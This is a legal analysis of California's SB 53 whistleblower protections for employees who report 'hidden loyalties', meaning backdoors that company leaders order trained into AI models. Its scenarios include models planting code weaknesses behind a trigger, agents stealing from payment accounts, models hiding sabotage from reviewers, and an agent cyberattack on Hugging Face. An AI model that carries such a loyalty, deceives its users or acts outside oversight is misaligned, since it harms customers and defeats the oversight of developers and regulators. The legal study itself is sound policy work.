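In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and irreversibly scrambled the data on the computers it reached. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Merck's policies expressly covered corrupted data, so its claim does not show what "property" means in a statute without such wording.

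Company totals like these also mix the cost of rebuilding systems with lost sales. But only a tenth of the NotPetya estimate would have to be property loss to reach $1 billion, and the attack destroyed a huge amount of data. If property includes intangible things such as data, NotPetya would very probably meet the threshold. If property means only physical things, it might not, since most of the machines worked again once their owners had wiped them and reinstalled the software. An employee in the code sabotage case would therefore have a much stronger claim if the planted weakness let someone destroy data than if it only let someone interrupt service.

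### A single incident

Suppose the leaders' coding model plants a weakness in the software of 2,000 firms and each firm loses $600,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. If one trigger activates every weakness on the same day, the losses arise from a single incident and exceed the $1 billion threshold. If intruders instead break into the firms separately over two years, a court could count 2,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

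Even in the first version, the total leaves little room for error. At $600,000 a firm, the same incident has to hit at least 1,667 firms to exceed $1 billion, as the law requires. If $100,000 of each loss were sales that did not count as property, the rest would total exactly $1 billion, which is not enough.

SB 53 does not explain how to count incidents. The definition refers to an incident "involving a foundation model doing" one of the listed things, so the natural unit is what the model does, not the leader's order or the training run that followed. This weakens an employee's argument that all the harm is a single incident because it came from one order. The company could add that the model wrote the weak code in 2,000 separate sessions and that different people exploited it at different times. Earlier drafts also included a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the company would cite the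 removal of those words as proof that a long campaign no longer counts.

The employee's best argument is that one coordinated operation is one incident, however many victims it has. The argument has some support in *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), where a California appeals court held that 653 thefts of diesel fuel could be a single occurrence under an insurance policy if they belonged to one organized scheme. But the court was interpreting a contract, and few people would call two years of thefts one incident.

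An attack can last several days and involve many agents and still be one incident. The California Attorney General describes the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, as one cyberattack and treats similar attacks by OpenAI's agents as separate ones. This way of counting probably doesn't matter to the suit, but it matches ordinary usage.

A danger disclosure concerns a risk, so the employee usually has to predict what form the harm will take. The design of the loyalty may help. Training data in which the same date or command triggers every weakness suggests a simultaneous attack. A model that quietly writes poor code, with no common trigger, suggests losses scattered over years. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the same problem arises with deaths, since a model could threaten to kill hundreds of people through separate channels at different times and the risk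 might not be reportable.

### The danger must be to public health or safety

For a danger disclosure, Section 1107.1(a)(1) requires both a catastrophic risk and a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from it. Deaths and serious injuries easily satisfy the second requirement, but loss of property may not.

In an extreme version of the agent theft case, unsupervised agents drain $1.2 billion from the accounts of a few investment funds in one night. The money is property, theft is on the law's list, and one night's coordinated thefts are plausibly a single incident, so the plan could be a catastrophic risk. But if the funds' clients only lose money, it is hard to identify anyone whose health or safety is in danger. An employee who reported the plan to the Attorney General as a danger might therefore have no protection under SB 53's provision on reporting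 dangers, although the general whistleblower law would protect a report of the theft itself.

An employee could argue that this reading makes the $1 billion threshold useless, because a purely financial disaster would never qualify, but that is only partly right. The threshold still matters for an attack that wrecks a power station or a water plant, which could cost over $1 billion and plainly endanger the public even if nobody could foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also matters outside danger disclosures, since the transparency duties require large developers to manage catastrophic risks of both kinds. AGORA's copy of the act includes an instruction to construe it liberally, which helps the employee slightly, but a court could not easily use it to disregard the words "health or safety".

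SB 53's wording resembles an older federal rule that protects civil servants who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. California courts need not follow that approach, but it suggests an employee should describe a concrete chain of events. Under that approach, a warning that a compromised model could shut down a named hospital group's payment system next month would be stronger than a warning that it could damage the economy.

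The state's lawyers seem to take a broad view of public danger. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the lawsuit raises the prospect of attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions. Attacks on the first three could plainly kill people, and the lawsuit lists financial institutions alongside them. A long banking failure could leave people unable to buy food or medicine, so a large enough financial attack might count, though simple theft from wealthy victims probably would not.

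### Is the threshold too high?

The Institute for Law & AI calls catastrophic risk "a high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and fears that it will discourage reporting. Dangers from AI are new and uncertain, so an employee can seldom say how much harm will follow. The Institute also notes that the law seems not to protect an employee who warns the government about a risk of 49 deaths. Such an event would usually also seriously injure at least two more people, which would meet the threshold. The Institute considers the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's existing whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

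Supporters of a high threshold can point to the act's purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "very light-touch" compared with SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers narrowed several definitions and excluded losses in equity value. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* warns that rules written too early may entrench policies that do not work, while rules written too late leave people exposed. Supporters can therefore argue that the state should first gather evidence about the gravest dangers. A high threshold also spares companies from treating every flawed product as a disaster and limits how often confidential information leaves the company.

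These are good reasons for limiting what companies must do, but weaker reasons for limiting what employees may disclose. A protected report to the Attorney General burdens a company much less than a duty to assess and publish, and it gives the state evidence it wants. The Legislature used almost the same definition for both purposes, so an employee who suspects a harm of $300 million can be left without protection.

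GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. That threshold covers incidents that have already happened, so the attack could still help an employee show that a similar model poses a catastrophic risk. The attack has led state officials to reconsider the reporting threshold, and in September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list of incidents that companies must report. The resulting proposals, listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, include broader incident reporting and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, but they do not lower the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

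## Does a model trained on a leader's order act without human oversight?

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if the harm is great and arises from an incident in which the model does one of three things. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons item). It may commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the no-oversight item). Or it may evade the control of its developer or user. A model that slanted medical advice to suit its beneficiary could injure thousands of people, but the risk would fall outside the definition unless the slant amounted to one of those crimes.

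The item on conduct without human oversight is a problem for an employee who reports a hidden loyalty, because a human leader ordered the loyalty and wants the harm. If the order counts as oversight, a theft is harder to report as a danger when the leader planned it than when the model malfunctioned.

### Weapons help for one person

The weapons item has no condition about oversight. It concerns assistance, which implies a human user, and that user can be a stranger, a customer or the chief executive. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists misuse of a model to help develop dangerous weapons among the subjects employees may report.

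None of the six test cases involves such weapons, but in a variant, leaders could order staff to train a model that refuses weapons questions from everyone except one person, whom it recognizes by a secret phrase. That could satisfy the weapons item regardless of who gave the order. The refusals would help the employee, because they suggest the developer knew the answers were dangerous. The employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that somebody might use the answers, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as a foreseeable result. The exception might also be innocent, since companies test what their models know about weapons and their testers need a version that answers. But a phrase known to one executive doesn't look like testing the way a written list of evaluators would.

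The main limit is an exclusion for information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Models are trained largely on published text, so a company could argue that its model only repeated what was already available. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an MIT classroom exercise that shows why this argument is open to dispute. Within an hour, students using various chatbots had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and detailed accompanying instructions. Much of that was probably in print somewhere, but perhaps not as a single answer that a beginner could follow. The committee attributes the danger to models "synthesizing expertise from different fields", which supports reading "form" to mean the complete answer rather than the separate pieces of information in it.

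The exclusion is even weaker when the model provides new information. The committee also mentions a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity and got 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Some were novel molecules, which nobody could have looked up. That system may have been too specialized to count as a foundation model. Advice on why the leader's own attempt failed would have no published equivalent either. And because the exclusion covers only information that a model outputs, it would not help a company whose model ordered the materials or operated the laboratory equipment.

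SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion probably covers authorized weapons research for a national laboratory, but not an executive's private access.

### The reading that human direction takes a crime outside the law

SB 53's item on conduct without human oversight covers cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. The law does not define "oversight", "intervention" or "supervision".

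The Institute for Law & AI thinks that the item excludes any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs a model to commit, "no matter how large the scale". It concludes that catastrophic risk covers only two kinds of danger, help with weapons and loss of control. Two other commentaries also stress autonomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarizes the item as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a crime or cyberattack "without meaningful human intervention". Neither discusses an order given during training.

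Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes catastrophic risk more loosely. Its examples include a model "being used" to orchestrate attacks on power grids or financial systems, which suggests a human attacker. But it does not explain how such an attack would meet the oversight condition, so it is weak evidence against the Institute's position.

Three features of the wording support the Institute. First, the item covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In ordinary English, a house with no heating, water or electricity lacks all three, so conduct with even one meaningful form of human involvement falls outside the item.

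Second, the phrase refers to any "human". The item on evading control specifies the model's "frontier developer or user". The no-oversight item does not require the overseer to be honest, authorized or acting for the company, so on its face a criminal's supervision counts as human oversight.

Third, the words "if committed by a human" suggest that no human committed the crime. If a leader deliberately uses a model to steal, the theft is the leader's crime, and there is no need to imagine a human in the model's place. An employee could reply that these words only identify the type of conduct. A model cannot be guilty of theft, so the drafters needed some way to describe what it did, and that description is still accurate when a human is also guilty. This reply is good, and it is stronger for cyberattacks, because the words do not apply to them.

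The legislative history also helps the company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, lists damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately from damage by a model that "autonomously" does something criminal. Under that version, a cyberattack counted even if a human ran it. SB 53 applies the oversight condition to both. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes an earlier draft that required only that crimes involve "limited human intervention". A company would argue that lawmakers chose to leave human-directed attacks to other laws.

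Other laws do cover cyberattacks that humans direct. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said AI companies must ensure their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. "Enable" includes attacks that humans direct, but Bonta was describing companies' general responsibilities, not interpreting SB 53.

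### The reading that an order is not oversight

The Institute uses the word "directed," which does not appear in the no-oversight item. That item refers to oversight, intervention and supervision. Overseeing or supervising a task means watching over it while somebody does it, and intervening means stepping in. Someone who pays an arsonist and then leaves the country, for example, has directed a fire without supervising it.

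The item also ties the missing oversight to the "conduct" in which the model is "engaging". A model trained on a leader's order in March may steal in October from a victim nobody had in mind in March, and the leader may not know that the theft is under way. On this reading, oversight depends on what humans do around the time of the act, and they may do nothing if the model chooses its own acts.

An employee might add that humans train every model, so if training counted as oversight, no model could ever act without it. But the company need only claim that training a model to commit a particular kind of crime is oversight. The item would then still cover a model that starts stealing while pursuing a legitimate task.

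A better argument comes from comparing the no-oversight item with the item on evading control. A model that commits crimes against the wishes of both its developer and its user will often also be evading their control, so the no-oversight item would add little if it covered only crimes that no human wanted. It adds much more if it also covers crimes that somebody wanted and the model carried out alone.

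Background documents support this reading to some extent. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis quotes a description of AI agents as systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", then gives examples of tasks on which people have tested them, including online shopping and cyberattacks. A person gives an agent its shopping task, so the committee evidently saw no contradiction between a human setting the goal and the agent acting without human oversight. In its section on malicious uses, the analysis also warns that AI can find and exploit software weaknesses autonomously and that hostile states can take advantage of this, so there too an autonomous attack can serve a human purpose.

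The act's findings give an employee limited help. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. An employee could argue from this that hacking must include malicious hacking. But the weapons item already covers one malicious use, and a court would not normally let a general finding override a definition. The committee analysis also gives the company some support, since it classes models that act "without the direct control of a human overseer" as malfunctions, meaning the harm is unintended.

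The state's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the law took effect, shows that a company can start a process without overseeing it. OpenAI had chosen to run the tests that led to the attack, but the California Attorney General notes its claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which is consistent with the state's account. But nobody at OpenAI is said to have wanted the attack, so the episode does not settle what happens when a leader does want one.

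The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The Institute's statement concerns a model that a human directs to commit a particular cyberattack, murder or theft, and it was probably written with malicious users in mind. It does not necessarily cover a leader who gives a model a general aim and lets the model decide which crimes to commit.

### Analogies from other rules

No court has interpreted the no-oversight item, and no other law controls its meaning. The rules below are only analogies, and a California court could ignore all of them.

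SB 833, a 2025 California bill, addressed "human oversight" of AI in critical infrastructure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the bill's author wanted to put "a human in the loop". A human in the loop takes part while the system runs, so having once told it what to achieve is not enough. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly concerns people's ability to oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is not the aim of a leader who hopes the theft succeeds.

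The closest factual analogy is the U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if the weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon is autonomous even though a human activated it and wanted targets hit, because the weapon selects the targets. The directive also covers weapons supervised by an operator who can step in and stop an engagement.

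California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are relevant to what counts as "meaningful" human oversight. A business can claim human involvement in a decision only if the person understands the system's output, reviews it and has the authority to change the result. An employee who approves everything without review would not qualify, but the test doesn't require good motives, so a person with criminal intent could pass it.

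Under California's legal ethics rules, a lawyer can be responsible for an assistant's misconduct either by ordering it or by failing to make reasonable efforts to supervise the assistant. Listing these separately suggests that giving an order is not a form of supervision.

### Three ways to run the same theft

Suppose company leaders order a model trained to steal for them, and customers later give agents based on it access to payment accounts. Whether the agents' thefts fall under the no-oversight item depends on what the leaders do next.

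**The leader triggers each act.** The leader sends a coded message that names an account, and the agent empties it. The company has the better case here, because a human chose the victim and the moment. That is a meaningful "intervention" in the ordinary sense, and the Institute's statement fits exactly. The employee could point out that nobody supervised how the agent got the money, but leaving the method to the agent does not by itself make it unsupervised. The employee's argument gets stronger as each message leaves more to the agent. A single message telling it to begin, followed by six weeks of thefts of its own choosing, is closer to a standing goal.

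The employee's case is strongest when the leader sets a standing goal and the model picks the targets. Nobody contacts the agents after training. They decide whom to rob, when and how, and the leader sees only a growing balance. The words "conduct", "no" and "supervision" all favor the employee, as does the military analogy. The company would argue that a human wanted the thefts, but the item concerns oversight, not desire. A court should probably accept the employee's argument.

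In a harder case between these two, the leaders fix a list of victims and a date during training, then never contact the model again. The Institute's reading excludes this crime because the leaders directed it in detail, but no human is present when it happens. The text slightly favors the employee, because leaders who only set a schedule do not watch the model or step in. The company could fairly answer that choosing every victim in advance is more control than most supervisors exercise.

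**The leader watches but never intervenes.** The agents choose the targets and report each theft to the leader, who could stop them and does not. The condition requires that all three forms of involvement be missing, so the lack of intervention alone does not satisfy it. The outcome depends on whether the watching is "meaningful" oversight. If "meaningful" means informed and able to stop the conduct, the leader's watching qualifies, and the crime falls outside the item. If it means able to protect the victims, the watching does not qualify. The word "human" is unqualified, which favors the company. The act calls for liberal construction, which favors the employee. So does the strange result of the company's reading, under which a theft would not count as a catastrophic risk because the leader responsible for it was watching.

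The agents' speed may decide some of these cases. If they make 3,000 transfers in eight hours, a leader who watched the whole time would have less than ten seconds for each, and a court could find that too little time for meaningful oversight. A leader who reads one summary a week has an even weaker claim of oversight.

### The people whom the loyalty deceives

People other than the leaders may also check what the model does. A customer's staff may approve payments, an engineer may review the code the model writes, and the developer's safety team may monitor conversations. A company could argue that any of them supplies the oversight, and that the no-oversight item therefore never applies to a product that people use under normal controls.

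The employee's best argument is that the oversight was not "meaningful." An engineer who approves a file without noticing a planted weakness has overseen the writing of the file but not the sabotage, because the model was meant to hide it. A hidden loyalty works only if it defeats this kind of review. The argument is weaker where a reviewer could have caught the act but was careless. If a clerk saw a $4 million transfer to an unknown account and approved it without question, a company could argue that meaningful oversight existed and failed.

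### What an employee can know at the time of the order

An engineer who receives the order usually sees the training data but not what the leader does later. Examples in which the model acts only after a fixed phrase suggest that somebody intends to trigger each act. Examples that reward the model for spotting its own opportunities across many settings, with no outside signal, suggest that the model is meant to pursue a standing goal. An engineer who describes these features to the Attorney General makes a much stronger danger disclosure than one who reports only that the model will steal.

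Section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause to believe, and no court has chosen between the two readings, so an employee who relied on the text could argue that the belief was reasonable even if a court later sided with the Institute. The company would answer that the standard excuses mistakes about facts, not about the meaning of the statute. Employees worried about this answer should also describe the order as a plan to commit a crime, because the general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected violations whether or not a human supervised the conduct.

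Each message to a corrupted model leaves a record, so a leader who wants deniability has reason to prefer a standing goal, the design SB 53 is most likely to cover. But a standing goal seems harder to build, since even Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty needed far more training examples than a simple backdoor. The first plots that employees encounter may therefore use triggers, and if the leader activates the trigger each time, the no-oversight item probably will not apply.

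## Can a model evade control, or be changed without authority, when the order came from the top?

If a leader triggers each theft personally, SB 53's no-oversight item probably does not apply. Unless the plan involves weapons, an employee who learns of it is left with only the control item, which covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." That item seems a poor fit for a loyalty that leaders ordered, because a model that serves the people who run the company appears to be doing what its developer wants.

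If a company's leaders ordered the hidden loyalty, the company could argue that they speak for it, so it authorized the change and nobody deceived it. The company could use this argument against two of the four events that SB 53 calls critical safety incidents. One requires "unauthorized" access to a model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them. The other requires a model to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".

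The employee can reply that the developer is the company, a legal person separate from everyone who runs or owns it, and that an officer can betray the company. On this view, a chief executive who secretly retrains a model to serve personal ends has taken it out of its developer's control. The strength of this reply depends on who gave the order and who else knew about it.

### Who is the developer?

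AGORA's copy of the act defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A chief executive is a person, but the rest of the act describes a developer as having a website, annual revenue, officers and directors. The act also calls anyone who controls another person, directly or indirectly, that person's "affiliate". A founder who controls a developer is therefore its affiliate, which implies that the two are legally separate persons.

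Two of the act's rules also imply that insiders can act against the company. A large frontier developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". If everything an insider did counted as the company's act, an internal party could never make an unauthorized change. The other rule lets a company withhold an internal report from an officer or director accused in it, so the Legislature evidently thought that a company could investigate a report about its own director.

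Neither rule covers when an insider's act counts as the company's own. A court would probably turn to agency law, the rules about people who act for others. In agency law, the company is the "principal" and its officers are its "agents", whereas the researchers use "principal" to mean the beneficiary of a hidden loyalty. Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, and courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to the powers of directors and officers. The California rules may therefore apply only by analogy, though most states share the main principles.

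### Permission and knowledge

Agency law distinguishes what a company permitted from what it knew. Permission matters most in deciding whether a modification was "unauthorized", and knowledge matters most in deciding whether there was deception.

The company starts with an advantage on the question of permission. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 2330* (2026), an agent represents the principal "for all purposes" within the scope of the agent's actual or apparent authority. Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009) includes in an agent's authority both what the principal intentionally gives and what the principal carelessly lets the agent believe they have. Agents may also do whatever is "necessary or proper and usual" in the ordinary course of business. Ordering a training run is usual for the head of an AI company, and a board that has left such decisions to the chief executive for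 years may have given them more authority than it intended.

Under the same code, even the broadest general authority does not allow agents to define the scope of their own role or to breach a trustee's duty of loyalty. An agent also can never have authority for an act that defrauds the principal if "the person with whom he deals" knows or suspects the fraud. That wording suggests an outsider, such as a buyer who colludes with a dishonest sales agent. By analogy, though, an engineer who suspects that the chief executive's order defrauds the company cannot treat it as the company's own.

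Section 2332 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and ought in good faith to pass on. An honest chief executive would tell the board about a hidden loyalty, so a company could argue that it knew of the loyalty as soon as its chief executive did. But the section applies "as against a principal", so it naturally helps people who want to hold a company to what its officers knew. A company that relies on its officer's guilty knowledge to defeat an employee's claim is using the rule for its own benefit.

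Courts also recognize exceptions. In *Peregrine Funding v. Sheppard Mullin* (2005), the California Court of Appeal said the law does not attribute an officer's knowledge to a company when the officer has no authority to bind it on the matter, or works with outsiders to defraud it. Section 5.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, states a broader "adverse-interest exception" for agents who act against the company, intending to serve only their own purposes or someone else's. This exception does not apply when a third party who dealt with the company in good faith needs protection, or when the company approves the act or knowingly keeps a benefit from it.

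The adverse interest exception is narrow. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes it as covering a course of conduct that is "entirely adverse" to the principal. Leaders' private interests often overlap with their companies'. For example, a loyalty that helps a candidate who promises light regulation of AI might also profit the company, and then the exception may not apply.

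A court can treat a chief executive's state of mind as the company's even when he has stolen from the company. The Harvard Law Review comment *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation* describes a founder and chief executive who moved $120 million of company money into outside accounts while assuring investors that the company was financially healthy. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed investors to attribute his fraudulent intent to the company because they had relied in good faith on what he told them as its head.

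A company accused of retaliation might cite this ruling, but the ruling was meant to protect innocent people from a dishonest officer. Using it against an employee who exposed such an officer would defeat that purpose. The comment criticizes the ruling for making innocent shareholders pay for a theft from their own company. Under both positions, a company and the officer looting it have different interests.

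### A chief executive acting alone

The employee's case is strongest if the chief executive tells two engineers to add planted conversations to the next post-training run and to hide this from the safety team and the board. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority only if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. A chief executive who hides an order from the board can hardly claim to believe that the board wants it. Agents also must not use the principal's property for their own purposes, and the model's weights belong to the company.

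It is harder to dispute that the company knew. If the money the agents steal goes to the chief executive's private accounts, the conduct is plainly adverse to the company. If it goes into the company's accounts to hide a bad quarter, a court could decide that the chief executive was serving the company, even if badly, and attribute the knowledge to it. That would weaken an argument that the model deceived its developer, but it would not settle whether the change was unauthorized, because the law can treat a company as knowing about something it never permitted.

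An engineer does not have to prove any of this, because Section 1107.1 requires only reasonable cause to believe it. How the order was given can provide that cause. An instruction to skip code review, leave a run out of the logs or say nothing to the safety team suggests that the company has not agreed to the order. The engineer's belief is much harder to defend if the order came through normal channels with every approval recorded, even if someone lied to get those approvals.

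A company that punishes the engineer also takes a risk if it argues that the order was authorized. It has to tell a court that it, not a rogue officer, planted the loyalty in a product it sold as trustworthy, and customers and regulators could use that statement against it. Many boards would rather disown the chief executive, but that would concede the employee's point that the order was unauthorized.

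### An order the board approved

A company's board directs its business under both California and Delaware law. If the directors know what the loyalty does and vote for it, the company has decided about as clearly as it can. The change is authorized, nobody has deceived the developer, and the model is under the developer's control, so the argument that the company is a separate person from its leaders fails.

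A change ordered from the top may still be unauthorized if the directors did not know what they were approving. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. Directors who approved an update described as improving "brand consistency" have not consented to a model that steals. California's Civil Code has similar rules for approval after the event. A company can approve an act by keeping the benefits "with notice thereof", but may withdraw that approval if it had "imperfect knowledge of the material facts".

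Under the Civil Code, later approval also cannot make an unauthorized act valid retroactively if that would harm third persons who have not consented. If an engineer reports a secret training run in March and the board approves it in April, the company might say that the run was authorized all along. The engineer could reply that the approval came too late to affect the disclosure. It is doubtful whether the company's own employee counts as a third person, but either way a court would judge reasonable cause by what the engineer knew in March.

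A change to a model's weights is not unauthorized merely because the leaders' order was criminal. The contrary argument is that no board can authorize a crime such as theft or sabotage, because companies exist to conduct lawful business and the Civil Code recognizes later approval only if the principal had "power to confer authority for such an act". But courts hold companies responsible for crimes that their leaders approved, and the Legislature could have written "unlawful" if it meant that. According to the American Law Institute, agents have to follow only their principal's "lawful instructions". That rule supports an engineer who refuses a criminal order, but it does not make the resulting change unauthorized.

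### A founder who controls the company

Two California decisions from 2005 suggest how courts might treat a founder. In *Peregrine Funding*, James Hillman helped run a fraud that allegedly cost investors over $300 million. Hillman and his wife owned all of one of the companies involved, and he controlled it, so nobody else's wishes could have counted as the company's. When a bankruptcy trustee later sued the company's lawyers on its behalf, the court attributed Hillman's fraud to the company and barred the claim.

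The California Court of Appeal reached a different result in *Casey v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2005). Officers including the chief executive and the chief financial officer had allegedly taken more than $36 million from their company, and a trustee sued the banks that handled the money. The court declined to attribute the fraud to the company at that stage because the complaint did not state who owned the company, who sat on its board or how many other officers it had. Without those facts, the court could not tell whether every relevant decision maker had taken part, or whether the wrongdoers had "dominated and controlled" the company.

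Both rulings came early in the litigation and concerned whether a company's trustee could sue someone else. Neither decides what "unauthorized" means in SB 53, but they suggest which facts a court would want to know.

A founder who is the sole owner and sole director resembles Hillman, and an employee would struggle to separate that founder's wishes from the company's. The term "affiliate" in SB 53 helps only a little, because the act uses it to calculate revenue, not to decide who speaks for a company.

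Control of most large developers is more complicated. A founder may hold a majority of the votes while outside investors own much of the company and several directors are independent. The founder could perhaps replace those directors within weeks, but until then the directors have the power to approve the order, and a founder who conceals it from them has bypassed them. A court should treat this founder much like any other chief executive acting alone. The employee's case weakens with each director who joined the plan, and little of it remains if all of them did.

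Engineers seldom know what directors have been told, but they can read the framework that a large frontier developer must publish and that must describe its internal governance practices. If the framework requires a safety committee to review changes before release and the founder bypassed the committee, the framework is good evidence that the change lacked authority.

### The control of the "user"

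The control item names the developer "or user", so an employee may not need to distinguish the company from its leaders. A model that secretly works against the person or organization using it may evade that user's control even if every director approved. SB 53 does not define "user", which could mean the person typing, the business that has built the model into its own product, or both.

Suppose a leader sends a coded message that makes an agent empty a customer's account. The no-oversight item probably does not apply, but the control item does not depend on whether a human was in charge. The customer decided what the agent could do with the account, and the agent did something else and concealed it. The customer lost control of the agent because the leader controlled it.

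The company would object that this reading brings back the human-directed crimes that the Legislature left out of the no-oversight item. But the two items still cover different conduct. A model that attacks a hospital at a criminal's request is following its user's instructions, so the attack falls outside the control item unless the model has evaded its developer's control. The employee's reading adds only cases in which a model acts against its own user, and those are a small share of the crimes that people could commit with AI.

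A second objection relies on the usual description of the control item, which the Institute for Law & AI paraphrases as a risk that a model will "escape human control". A model that obeys a chief executive has not done that. But the Legislature used the word "human" in the no-oversight item and named the developer and the user in the control item, so it appears to matter whose control the model evades. The company might answer that the drafters were listing whoever would be in charge at each stage, the developer during testing and the user after release. Even then, a released model that evades its user's control would qualify.

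It is less clear how much control a user has, since developers limit what models will do and models often refuse requests. "Evading" suggests getting around control, usually by concealment, so an open refusal or an ordinary bug should not count. A workable test would be whether the model did something the user would have stopped and hid it to prevent that. Under this test, a coding model that plants a weakness in a file and describes the file as secure has evaded its user's control.

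The clearest case of a model evading control is a government system that obeys a private leader instead of a lawful command from a public body or military unit. SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity should not help the company, since a model that disobeys the government is not carrying out the government's lawful activity. A model that only persuades is a much weaker case. A user it urges toward violence may be manipulated but can still close the conversation, so the model has not evaded the user's control in the ordinary sense.

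The statute's wording supports the employee's reading better than the company's. If the board approved the order and a human directs each crime, that reading may be the only basis for a danger disclosure. But no court appears to have considered it, and the harm must still be as large as the statute requires, so an employee should not rely on it alone.

### Unauthorized access or changes to weights

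The four critical safety incidents trigger reports and also help define who is a covered employee. Coverage depends on the risks an employee's job addresses, not on whether this loyalty is itself an incident. A security engineer who guards model weights against intruders is still covered even if a court finds that the leaders' order was authorized.

The first type of incident is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights that results in harm. The Labor Code definition counts property loss as harm, but the definition used for reporting does not. FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code sets no minimum amount, so one customer's loss of $5,000 would be enough. Training a model on planted conversations modifies its weights.

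A company could still argue that it had authorized the training run and that only the data was improper. That defense is weak if reviewers approved one set of conversations and somebody substituted another, because the permission covered only the set they saw. It is stronger if nobody reviews post-training data and the engineers had general permission to choose it.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) offers an analogy for people who misuse access they legitimately hold. A Georgia police sergeant took money to search a license plate database. His credentials were valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal hacking statute, because the database was open to him and only his purpose was improper. By the same logic, a chief executive who holds every permission needed to start a training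 run does not make an unauthorized change just because the motive is corrupt.

The analogy to *Van Buren* is limited because SB 53 does not use the federal statute's definition. SB 53 also lists modification separately from access, so a person with valid access could still make an unauthorized change. The Supreme Court also worried about turning everyday breaches of computer rules into federal crimes, while an incident under SB 53 mainly triggers a report. *Van Buren* would help the employee where the company's systems contain a real barrier. If a release needs a second person's approval and the chief executive orders staff to get around that requirement, the employee could point to the evasion as well as the executive's motive.

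If harm follows, an order from a chief executive acting alone probably leads to this kind of incident, especially when staff bypassed a review, but an order from a fully informed board does not. For a founder's order, the answer depends on how far the company can make decisions independently of the founder. The same answers apply when a leader copies the weights for private use.

### A loyalty in the system prompt

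A leader could write the instructions into the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before each conversation, instead of training them into the model. Changing a system prompt changes no weights, so it cannot be this kind of incident, whoever ordered it. The model also wouldn't have a hidden loyalty under the strict definition, since nobody trained the behavior into it. An employee could still make a danger disclosure, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer uses and deploys a model and depends on what the model does, regardless of how it came to do it.

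Cheddar reports that in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI's chatbot Grok posted claims about the persecution and "genocide" of white people in South Africa in reply to X users, most of whom had asked about something else. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the chatbot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and core values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that somebody had "circumvented" its code review process for prompt changes.

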